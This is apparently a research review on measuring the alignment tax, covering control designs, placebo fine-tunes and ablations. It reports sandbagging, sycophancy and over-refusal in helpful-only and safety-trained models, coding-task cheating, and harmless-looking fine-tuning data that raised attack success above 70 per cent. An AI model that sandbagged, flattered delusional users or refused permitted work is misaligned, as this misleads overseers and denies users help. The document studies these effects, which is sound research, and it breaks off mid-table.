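A low learning rate can preserve a model's general abilities but also reduce what it gains from training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Galician. A small learning rate cut the average drop on four general tests from 14.3 points to 0.7, but the model's win rate in Galician against the original model, adjusted for ties, also fell, from 89.0 to 77.5 per cent. FINCH, the method the paper proposes, reached 90.0 per cent with an average drop of 2.4 points.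 A tax figure should therefore always be reported with the safety gain, because a team could otherwise report almost no tax when it had barely trained the model to be safer.

Giving both arms the same learning rate isn't enough, because the best rate depends on the data. Lin and colleagues found that more learning rates worked well when the examples contained only a final label than when they contained worked reasoning. Their theory offers an explanation. Under simplifying assumptions, the largest step that keeps forgetting below a limit $\varepsilon$ follows

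$$\lambda_{\max} \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where $s$ is the average number of tokens per example that the model considers unlikely. If alignment examples contain four times as many such tokens as the control's data, the largest safe step is half as big. A rate that works well for familiar text could thus do unnecessary damage with unfamiliar alignment data.

Researchers should give both arms the same range of learning rates and the same number of trial runs, and give capability the same weight when choosing each arm's final model. They can keep the most capable control model and the most capable aligned model among those that reach the required safety gain. The number of trials matters because the best of twenty noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of five. Picking the best score also tends to overstate the chosen model's capability, so the final test shouldn't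 include questions used for tuning.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used a matched-compute baseline to study alignment through reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model generate conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or willingness to accept correction, and came with criteria for grading the answer. They trained one model on 95 per cent standard reinforcement-learning data and 5 per cent trait conversations. The baseline started from the same point and used the same compute, but trained only on standard data.

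The trait model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment and public-benefit evaluations that the team had not built from the training data. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. The paper doesn't name the regressions. The benefits also spread between domains. When the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of cheating on coding tasks.

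The trait model differed from the baseline in both its conversations and its reward. To separate their effects, the team trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. Of ten representative evaluations, the trait model was significantly better than the baseline on seven and the third model on none. The conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and most of the benefit probably came from rewarding the traits.

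The team also compared the trait model's capabilities with the baseline's. A negative tax in the table means the trait model did better.

| Test | Baseline | Trait model | Tax (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | −4.7 | −7.1 to −2.2 |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | −4.8 | −10.7 to 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | −7.1 | −9.4 to −4.8 |
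| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | −1.2 | −5.9 to 3.5 |

This is good evidence that the trait model did not suffer a large loss on these tests, but weaker evidence that trait training makes models more capable. The paper reports no repeat runs, and its error bars cover only variation between test samples, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. A gain of 7 points in software engineering is surprising when the only change was to replace 5 per cent of the data with conversations about good conduct. The gain may be real, since the trait model also cheated less on coding tasks, but the experiment needs repeating. Capability scores for the third arm would have helped show whether the gain came from the conversations or the reward.

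The trait model also refused more often than the baseline, at 2.7 per cent versus 1.5 per cent in everyday conversations and 23.9 per cent versus 13.2 per cent on the alignment evaluations. Some of the extra refusals may have been appropriate, but the four capability tests could easily miss any that were not. Refusals don't explain most of the alignment gains, however. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

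One experiment lacked the matched baseline, as the team acknowledges. The team trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behaviour deteriorated in other areas. On a general test of misalignment, the trait model's score fell by 8 points, while the comparison model's fell by 36. But the comparison model was taken from before the reinforcement-learning stage, so it had had neither the trait training nor the standard training. Any reinforcement learning of that length might have made the model harder to corrupt, whether or not it rewarded good traits.

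### Adding alignment data to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems makes it better aligned. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material (midtraining). The main aligned model trained on the same data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems choosing to act in aligned ways. In test scenarios related to those documents, it chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the baseline. Both models then went through identical SFT and DPO before the capability tests.

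The compute was nearly, but not exactly, equal because the synthetic documents were added to the ordinary data instead of replacing some of it. The baseline's base training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the 6-operation rule, and the aligned arm's took 1 per cent more. Training the baseline on 1 per cent more ordinary text would probably have improved it very slightly, so the measured tax may be a little too low.

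Two other arms received the synthetic documents later. One got 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. The other got the same amount in an extra stage after midtraining, together with 500 million tokens of repeated midtraining data. The baseline had no such stage, so comparing it with the second arm can't separate the effect of the alignment documents from the effect of the extra training. Another control, given a billion tokens of midtraining data in that extra stage, would have separated the two.

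| Model after post-training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | IFEval | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53% | 85% | 66% | 62% | 49% |
| Synthetic documents throughout | 51% | 74% | 55% | 62% | 45% |
| Synthetic documents in midtraining | 47% | 83% | 58% | 62% | 47% |
| Synthetic documents in an extra stage | 47% | 83% | 63% | 61% | 47% |

Tice and colleagues put the average loss at 2 to 4 points and call the safety tax minimal, but losses on some tests were larger. The model that read the documents throughout scored 11 points lower than the baseline on ARC-Easy (school science) and on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The paper describes MMLU scores as largely consistent, yet both arms that received the documents late scored 6 points lower on it.

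It isn't clear how much of this came from the alignment data, because there was only one run per arm. The model trained on the documents throughout also received its training data in a different order. The midtraining arm gives the cleanest comparison, because it started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the baseline, and it lost 2 points on average. Tice and colleagues could not repeat the full pretraining because each run takes about 20,000 H100 hours. Midtraining processes only about a tenth as many tokens, so they could have repeated just that stage with much less compute to find out whether the 2-point loss was more than chance.

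## Controls that leave out only the alignment content

A baseline trained on ordinary data usually differs from an aligned model in the topics, lengths and authors of its training examples, and any of these differences could change a benchmark score. To isolate the effect of the alignment content, researchers need a control that matches the aligned model in everything else. They can replace the alignment data with neutral examples of the same form, remove it from a larger training mix, or use a model trained for helpfulness but not for refusal.

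### Placebo fine-tunes

A placebo fine-tune should match the alignment fine-tune in everything except the alignment content, so researchers start both from the same checkpoint.

Researchers can match the placebo most closely by building it one example at a time. For each alignment example, they write or select a neutral partner with about the same number of tokens in the question, the reasoning and the answer. The partner should also have the same number of turns, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) and chat template. If each partner takes the same place in the training order as its alignment example, both arms process similar lengths at every step and use almost the same compute.

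The answers in both datasets should come from the same source. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a test in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on either its own answers or answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 63.7 per cent on general tasks with its own answers and 69.0 per cent with Claude's. The attack success rate, the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeed, rose from 11.4 to 26.2 per cent. A team that let the model write its own refusals but took the placebo answers from Claude could therefore measure a tax of about 5 points that came from the choice of author.

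It's harder to decide what counts as neutral content. Researchers can match the data very closely by keeping the questions and changing only the answers. However, this doesn't work for refusal data, because the natural alternative to refusing a harmful request is to fulfil it. A model trained on such answers would learn the opposite of alignment, so it would be a second treatment rather than a placebo. Harmless questions with answers of the same length make a better control for refusal data. In reinforcement learning, researchers can keep the conversations and change the reward, as OpenAI did with the arm it rewarded for general helpfulness.

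### What placebos have revealed about harmful training

Two studies of harmful training show how such controls work in practice. The training in both made models behave worse, so their results are not estimates of the alignment tax, but the same control design can be used to measure it.

Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. They trained a placebo with the same LoRA configuration on correct medical advice. They gave the models 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations and counted how often each recommended urgent care.

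| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change from the original model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | | |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% | −18.3 points | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Placebo (correct advice) | 36.6% | +7.5 points | −4.3 to 18.3 |

The model trained on harmful advice scored 25.8 points below the placebo, with an interval from −37.6 to −14.0. This is good evidence that the harmful content caused the drop, because the same amount of training on other medical answers did not lower the rate.

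The size of the effect is less certain. Correct medical advice probably includes recommendations to see a doctor, so the placebo may have taught the model some of the behaviour the researchers were measuring. Part of the 25.8 points could then be a benefit of good advice. The placebo's rise is only 7 of the 93 prompts, and its interval includes zero, so the rise could also be due to chance.

A less closely related placebo avoids this problem. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same team used creative writing as the placebo. The original model recommended urgent care for 46.2 per cent of the prompts, the model trained on the placebo for 48.4 per cent, and the model trained on harmful advice for 2.2 per cent.

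The creative-writing placebo also prevented a false conclusion. When the researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt, the original model recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the model trained on harmful advice changed little. Without the placebo, the harmful advice would have seemed to make the model less sensitive to the warning. But the placebo model didn't respond significantly either, and the two fine-tuned models' responses differed by only 3.2 points (interval −12.9 to 7.5). The experiment therefore doesn't show that the harmful advice reduced sensitivity, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect.

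*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used matched controls in a much larger experiment, with eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, the control models trained on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The researchers measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 for the controls, so fine-tuning alone did not make the models misbehave.

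A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. This is only one run, but it suggests that matching the topic and format may not be enough.

The same paper also compares capability on science questions, school maths and instruction following. The models trained on harmful data lost 1.36 points on average and their controls gained 0.14, a difference of 1.50 points. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the paired runs shared a seed, so the difference for any single pair could easily be due to chance.

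### How a placebo can fail

Content can also have a much larger effect than the 1.5-point average. Training on wrong answers to maths problems lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, by 22.6 points on average across the eight models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore leaves a benchmark out of its capability average when the training data covers the same subject. The same rule makes sense for the alignment tax, because if the placebo contains maths problems, a maths benchmark will partly measure how good those problems were as practice.

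Harmless filler can also make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen to change the model's weights in a similar way to harmful ones. The attack success rate rose above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random ones. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were especially common among the chosen examples.

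A placebo will rarely be that damaging unless someone designs it to be. But lists and maths are popular choices for filler, and a placebo that weakens safety makes the aligned model's safety gain look larger than it is. If the starting checkpoint refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests, the placebo 45 per cent and the aligned model 90 per cent, the safety gain is 45 points against the placebo but only 30 against the checkpoint. Researchers should report the safety scores of all three models so that readers can see whether the placebo has inflated the gain.

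A placebo can also match the alignment data too closely. If a developer's refusals contain only a sentence of reasoning and the placebo copies this, both models may learn to reason too briefly. Subtracting one model's score from the other's would cancel the loss in performance, although users of the aligned model would still experience it. The resulting estimate is right for a researcher studying the content of refusals, but too low for a developer deciding whether to use the dataset as it stands.

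### Leaving alignment data out of a full mix

Developers often mix alignment examples with data on maths, coding and general conversation. To get a capability-only control for such a mix, researchers can run an ablation: they remove the alignment examples and train the model again on the rest.

Meta ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 while developing Llama 2-Chat. The team kept a set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the model much safer, while its average helpfulness score stayed constant.

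Varying the amount of safety data in steps is a good idea, because a steady fall in scores as the amount increases is harder to explain by chance than a single difference. But Meta measured helpfulness with its own reward model, which predicted what human raters would prefer, so its scores could miss a loss in maths or coding. The largest mix was also about 11 per cent bigger than the one without safety data, so the extra training might have made up for some of any loss.

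False refusals increased with the amount of safety data, but even with all of it, Llama 2-Chat refused only about 0.05 per cent of the prompts in the helpfulness test. It refused a far larger share of the 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested the safety data in an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. When they removed this data from supervised fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and the other scores barely changed. This is evidence against a large tax from the safety data at that stage. The test doesn't cover later stages, where preference training or reinforcement learning could reduce capabilities.

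The overall average in such an experiment can be misleading if it includes the safety score. If the safety score is one of a dozen and falls by 18.4 points, the average falls by about 1.5 points, so the model trained without safety data would look less capable even if its other scores were unchanged. Researchers should leave safety scores out of the average they use to calculate the tax.

Removing the safety data also leaves some alignment in place, since a model with none would presumably score well below 74.7 on safety. Other parts of the mix may contain refusals, and pretraining data includes many examples of people declining to help with something harmful. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the research programme MATS, reports that some base models trained to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations still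 often refused harmful requests. An ablation therefore measures the tax of adding this safety data, which may be smaller than the tax of everything that makes the model safe.

The models in both experiments are now far behind the best, so the results may not hold for current ones. But researchers can repeat the Tülu 3 comparison on new benchmarks without training anything, because the Allen Institute released the model trained without safety data. Featherless AI still hosts it as *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT no safety data*.

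The institute's newer Olmo 3 is a better starting point for a new experiment. Its post-training data is public, and Tice and colleagues have already rerun the supervised and DPO stages on their own models. They list each dataset, and together the datasets contain about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, contains 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. To build the control, researchers would remove every safety dataset from both stages and change nothing else.

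Some safety data may have entered Olmo 3 before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that its midtraining mix includes 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which originally contained safety examples. Unless they filtered those out, even the base model has had some safety training. A post-training ablation would then measure only the tax of the safety data added at that stage. Measuring the full tax would require branching off before midtraining, which would take much more compute.

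### Shrinking the mix or filling the gap

Once researchers have removed the alignment data, they have to decide what to put in its place.

| What replaces the alignment data | Amount of training | What the difference in scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Less than the aligned model | The alignment content and the extra training together |
| More of the ordinary mix | The same | The alignment data compared with ordinary data that could have taken its place |
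| Placebo examples | The same | The alignment content alone |

If a developer would have trained for less time without the alignment data, it is right to leave the gap from removing that data empty. If the developer has a fixed compute budget, it is better to fill the gap with ordinary data, because that is how the freed compute would be used. The added examples should be fresh ones from the same sources as the existing ordinary data. Repeating old examples works less well, since a model usually learns less from a second pass and may start to memorise them.

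Whether to replace the removed alignment data matters more when that data is a large part of the mix. CoCoNot is only about 0.5 per cent of Olmo 3's supervised examples, so removing it hardly changes the amount of training. When safety data makes up a tenth of the mix, as in Meta's largest one, the effect of training on less data could be as large as the tax. Lambert and colleagues found that training on less of the Tülu 3 mix lowered scores, so a control without replacement data may be less capable because it has seen less data, which would make the tax look too small.

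If there is no fresh ordinary data left to add to the control, researchers can remove ordinary examples from the aligned arm instead. Suppose the full mix has 900,000 ordinary examples and 100,000 safety examples of similar length. The control trains on the 900,000 ordinary examples, and the aligned arm trains on all 100,000 safety examples and a random 800,000 of the ordinary ones. Both arms have 900,000 examples, and the difference between them comes from replacing 100,000 ordinary examples with safety examples.

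Random removal is also a useful control when researchers filter a mix for safety. Reddy and colleagues used a method to find examples in the Tülu 3 mix that looked harmless but made models less safe, and removed the worst 20 per cent, or about 188,000 of 939,343 examples. Training on the filtered mix reduced the success rate of one automated attack by up to 22 per cent compared with the full mix, while capability mostly stayed the same or improved. This comparison can't separate the effect of removing those particular examples from the effect of training on fewer examples. Training another model on the mix with a random 20 per cent removed would separate them.

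### Helpful-only models

Developers train helpful-only models mainly to test for dangerous capabilities, because refusals can hide how much a model knows about subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes testing several snapshots of both helpful-only and safety-trained versions.

Comparing such pairs can misestimate the tax of harmlessness training if the two snapshots come from different points in training, or from runs that differ in other ways. The helpful-only version also needs to be an ordinary model in every respect except its refusals, and there is growing evidence that many helpful-only models aren't.

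*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers repeated their experiments on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o to test whether safety training affects how easily a model becomes misaligned. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the helpful-only model already gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, because of a few narrow problems such as dangerous advice to vulnerable users. After training on incorrect information, it became highly misaligned, much like the safety-trained version. Researchers who use a helpful-only model should therefore test its behaviour before comparing anything with it.

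*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five helpful-only models, three based on Claude (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and two based on Qwen. Several of the defects it found could distort an estimate of the alignment tax.

- **Sycophancy.** Four of the five models supported users who expressed delusions. Training a model to accept every request may also have taught it to accept false statements. A helpful-only model could then score badly on questions that contain a false premise, which would make the safety-trained model look better by comparison.
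- **Remaining refusals.** The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. If refusals count as wrong answers, a comparison model that still refuses lowers the estimated tax.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** Researchers call this sandbagging. They gave the models simple arithmetic problems together with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the standard Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models did so less than their standard versions or about as much.

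Sandbagging is the most worrying of these for a capability comparison because it lowers the score that researchers want to measure. In the test, the standard Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it, whereas the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The gap may therefore reflect how closely each model follows instructions more than a general tendency to underperform. Sandbagging probably has little effect on ordinary benchmarks, which don't give the model such a goal.

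The study also trained its own helpful-only models and placebo models. For the placebo models, the researchers replaced the data that affected alignment with the same amount of harmless data. These models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so the defects came at least partly from the helpful-only training and not just from fine-tuning. Other versions of that training reduced several of the problems, so the defects aren't unavoidable in helpful-only models, although sycophancy mostly remained.

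A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving the safety parts out of post-training, or by taking a finished safety-trained model and training it further to comply. The further training adds content of its own and can cause forgetting, so the resulting model may be less capable than one that never had safety training. If it loses 3 points, the estimated tax will be 3 points too low, and a tax of 2 points will look like a gain of 1. Only a model whose developer left out the safety parts and changed nothing else is a good comparison for measuring the tax.

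### Choosing a control

The best control depends mostly on how the alignment content enters training. When it forms a separate stage with its own dataset, researchers should use a placebo. When it is part of a larger mix, they should retrain without it and fill the gap with other data. They should use ordinary data if they want to advise a developer with a fixed budget, and placebo examples if they want to study the content. When alignment comes from a reward, they should keep the same prompts and replace the reward.

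A helpful-only model is a useful control for measuring how much capability a finished product lost through harmlessness training, provided the developer can document that the two versions were otherwise trained identically. Outside researchers seldom have that information, so they can still report the comparison but shouldn't base their main estimate on it.

### A placebo for short refusals

Refusal data for reasoning models often differs from ordinary data in both content and length. Reasoning models normally write out long working before they answer, but in some safety datasets, such as DirectRefusal, a harmful request is followed by very brief reasoning and a refusal. If a model trained on this data gets worse at maths, the cause may be that it learned to refuse or that it learned to think less.

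Suppose a dataset has 1,000 such examples. The placebo would consist of 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning and answers.

| Property | Refusal data | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A harmful request | A harmless question of the same length, plus or minus 10 per cent |
| Reasoning | About 25 tokens, concluding that the request is harmful | About 25 tokens, working out the answer |
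| Answer | About 30 tokens, declining | About 30 tokens, answering correctly |
| Wording | Many answers share an opening phrase | The same share of answers have a common opening phrase |
| Author | One model or team of writers | The same model or team |
| Topic | One recognisable kind of request | One recognisable kind of question, absent from the benchmarks |
| Training | Fixed settings and order | The same settings, with each partner in the same position |

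Questions about houseplant care would work well as a placebo. For example, the question could be what time of day is best for watering, the reasoning could be that less water evaporates when it is cool, and the answer could be early morning. The starting model should already answer nearly all the questions correctly, so that the placebo teaches it no new facts. The answers shouldn't include refusals or warnings, because those are part of the content the placebo is supposed to leave out.

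The placebo should cover a narrow topic, such as houseplants, so that the model can learn to think briefly only about that topic. Harmful requests are easy to recognise, so a model trained on short refusals may similarly learn to think briefly only when it is about to refuse. If the placebo's short answers covered every kind of harmless question, the model might learn to think briefly about everything, including the benchmark problems. The placebo model would then lose more ability than the aligned model, and the tax would look too small or even negative. A second placebo on another topic, such as etiquette, would help to check whether the result depends on the choice of topic.

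Researchers should also measure how long each model reasons on the benchmarks. If the placebo-trained model's reasoning becomes shorter than the aligned model's, the match has failed and researchers need a different placebo. They should also check the refusal rate on harmful requests, which the placebo training should leave close to the starting checkpoint's.

A further placebo can separate the effect of short reasoning from that of refusing. It uses the same harmless questions but gives each one reasoning of the length the starting model would normally write. Let $S_0$ be the starting checkpoint's expected score, $S_L$ the score of the placebo with long reasoning, $S_P$ that of the placebo with short reasoning and $S_A$ that of the aligned model. The before-and-after loss then has three parts:

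$$S_0 - S_A = (S_0 - S_L) + (S_L - S_P) + (S_P - S_A)$$

The first bracket is the loss from fine-tuning on harmless questions with reasoning of normal length, the second is the loss from short reasoning, and the third is the loss from the refusals. With hypothetical scores of 60, 59, 53 and 51, the total loss of 9 points would consist of 1 point from fine-tuning, 6 from short reasoning and 2 from refusals. The developer could then try writing refusals with longer reasoning, which might avoid much of the 6-point loss without making the model less safe.

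The placebo with long reasoning trains on more tokens, so part of the middle bracket could come from the extra training. To check this, researchers can also test a checkpoint of that model saved when it had processed as many tokens as the other placebo. If the checkpoint's score is close to the final model's, the extra tokens made little difference.

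## Comparing several checkpoints and several runs

Even with a good control, testing only the finished model in each arm can give a misleading estimate of the tax. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so the difference depends partly on where each run stopped. A loss may also be temporary, like the one in Yuan's study, where a formatting change partway through training caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Longer training often makes a model better aligned but less capable, so the stopping point determines how much alignment the developer gained in return for the lost capability. Researchers can deal with these problems by testing several checkpoints from each run and repeating the runs with different seeds.

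### How the trade-off changes during training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Lin and colleagues who compared learning rates, followed this trade-off through a training run in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions and then aligned it with a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so whether alignment appeared to raise or lower them could depend on when the team stopped training.

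The team then compared ways of reducing the loss, including stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds, penalising changes to the weights, and training with LoRA. These methods preserved more capability but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1$$

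Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after RLHF, and $w$ is the aligned model's share of the average. Averaging requires no further training, so researchers can trace a whole curve by varying $w$. The paper recommends a ratio of 0.2 and reports that it reduces the tax without lowering alignment performance. Taken literally, the formula would then give the aligned model a share of only one fifth. A share of one fifth for the original model would fit the reported result better, so anyone repeating the experiment should test both.

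A version with different ratios for different layers also improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model that its developers had aligned with DPO.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 |

This suggests that Zephyr could have been aligned without losing as much capability. However, the differences are small and reported without margins of error.

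The OpenLLaMA curves show losses relative to the instruction-tuned checkpoint. No control was trained on ordinary data, so the losses include generic forgetting. The reward is also the score that training optimised, so it can rise without the model becoming better aligned. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using it makes their comparison with DPO unfair, because DPO doesn't optimise that reward directly. A new study should therefore measure the safety gain with an evaluation that no arm was trained on.

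### Comparing methods at the same safety gain

To draw such a curve with a control, researchers save checkpoints in every arm after the same amounts of compute, for example a quarter, half and all of the budget. At each amount $c$ they calculate

$$G(c) = R_A(c) - R_C(c), \qquad T(c) = S_C(c) - S_A(c)$$

where $R$ is the safety score, $S$ is the capability score, and the subscripts mark the aligned arm ($A$) and the control ($C$). $G$ is the safety gain and $T$ is the tax. Plotting $T$ against $G$ gives one curve for each alignment method, and researchers can then compare the methods where their gains are equal. The figures below are invented.

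| Compute used | Method 1: gain | Method 1: tax | Method 2: gain | Method 2: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 0.2 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.8 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 40 | 2.5 | 55 | 3.0 |

At the final checkpoints, method 1 has the lower tax, but it also improved safety less. Method 2's curve reaches a safety gain of 40 points between the first two checkpoints, where its tax is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for method 1. Method 2 therefore has the lower tax for that safety gain. If one method never reaches the other's safety gain, the comparison should cover only the range that both reach.

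Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Checkpoints from the middle haven't gone through that phase, so a developer who wanted less training wouldn't release them. Where the budget allows, it is better to train separate runs of different lengths, each with a complete schedule. With the constant-rate schedules that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, researchers can instead branch off at several points in one run. Checkpoints from a single run are still useful for finding out when a loss appears.

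Researchers also need to decide in advance which checkpoint the main figure will come from. In Lin and colleagues' DPO run, loss and accuracy on held-out preferences were best after one epoch (a full pass through the data), but the reward was slightly higher after half an epoch. A team that chooses after seeing the results can easily pick the checkpoint with the result it wanted, even without meaning to.

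The simplest rule is to use the last checkpoint in both arms. If the developer would choose among checkpoints in practice, the study can select them by the same rule it uses for learning rates, with the same number of candidates in each arm. The final test must then use new questions and new safety prompts. If the safety prompts were reused, a checkpoint that passed the safety target by luck would keep its inflated score.

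Testing on new questions doesn't correct for a lucky training run, though. Lin and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more complex form of reinforcement learning that often collapsed in their experiments. They ran it with three seeds and kept the best run. If runs differ only by chance, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the measure used to choose it. A tax estimate should average over the seeds instead.

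### A geometric account of the trade-off

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives the shape that such a curve should have under simple assumptions. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which works like a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a given capability to another. Alignment training shifts the model's representations. The safety gain is how far they move in the safety direction, and the capability change is how far they move in the capability direction. For a given capability change, the largest possible safety gain is

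$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the safety gain, $\Delta_C$ is the capability change, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions. $B$ is the largest total shift that training allows, and it depends on how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model.

At 90 degrees, the formula becomes $\Delta_S = \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$. The safety gain is then largest when capability doesn't change, so there need not be any alignment tax. At 0 degrees, the formula becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$. If a positive $\Delta_C$ means that capability improves, as the definitions imply, then safety and capability rise together at 0 degrees, and the one-for-one loss occurs at 180 degrees. Young instead describes 0 degrees as the case in which the trade-off is unavoidable and a safety gain brings a nearly equal loss of capability,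 which is right only if the capability direction points towards lower capability.

An angle between 90 and 180 degrees shows why a tax is incomplete without a safety gain. With an angle of 120 degrees and $B = 1$, the formula gives these best possible outcomes:

| Safety gain | Capability lost |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |

Most of the safety gain comes with no alignment tax, but the tax rises steeply as the gain nears its maximum. Taxes of 0, 0.15 and 0.50 would all be correct for the same model, depending on how much of the gain the developer pursued.

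A real method may do worse than the formula's optimum. Young argues that weight averaging does, because it scales the safety gain and the capability change by the same factor and therefore follows a straight line. In the example, an equal average of the original model and the most strongly aligned one would have a safety gain of 0.50 and a capability loss of 0.25, although a gain of 0.87 is possible with no loss. Averaging raised Zephyr's win rate as well as its other scores, which the straight line can't explain, but the different ratios for different layers might.

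The theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to fixed directions, and it holds only for fairly small changes to the model. Young shows that it is consistent with several earlier results, including those of Lin and colleagues, but acknowledges that these fits were made after the fact and that similar theories would fit equally well. Young proposes a stronger test, which is to measure the angles before alignment training and use them to predict which capabilities will suffer most.

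### Side effects that appear late

Training can have side effects that begin only after a model has learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code and trained controls on secure code. They saved about eight checkpoints per run to find out when emergent misalignment began. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not significantly less aligned than its control. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

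Alignment training may follow the same pattern, with most of the safety gain coming early and most of the capability loss coming late. The experiment measured misalignment, not capability, so it doesn't show this, but it is a good reason to test early checkpoints. The timing also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, the models became misaligned after learning only about 39 per cent of the task on average. None could learn 90 per cent of the task without becoming misaligned.

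The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if it did not differ significantly from the control. A noisy test can miss a small difference, so some of these checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned.

The researchers had no access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. This kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance and removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. Outside researchers who can't save checkpoints could trace a rough trade-off curve by training several models at different learning rates.

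### Sensitivity to a single setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of the setting β. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger alignment pressure. In the standard derivation of DPO, however, β weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a higher value should keep the model closer to where it started. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive capabilities are to β than of how more alignment affects them.

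The study scored capability by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to a correct and an incorrect answer. A positive score means the correct answer was more probable. Mistral-7B's arithmetic scores stayed between 2.65 and 2.75 at the values below, but its logic scores changed sign several times.

| β | Logic score |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
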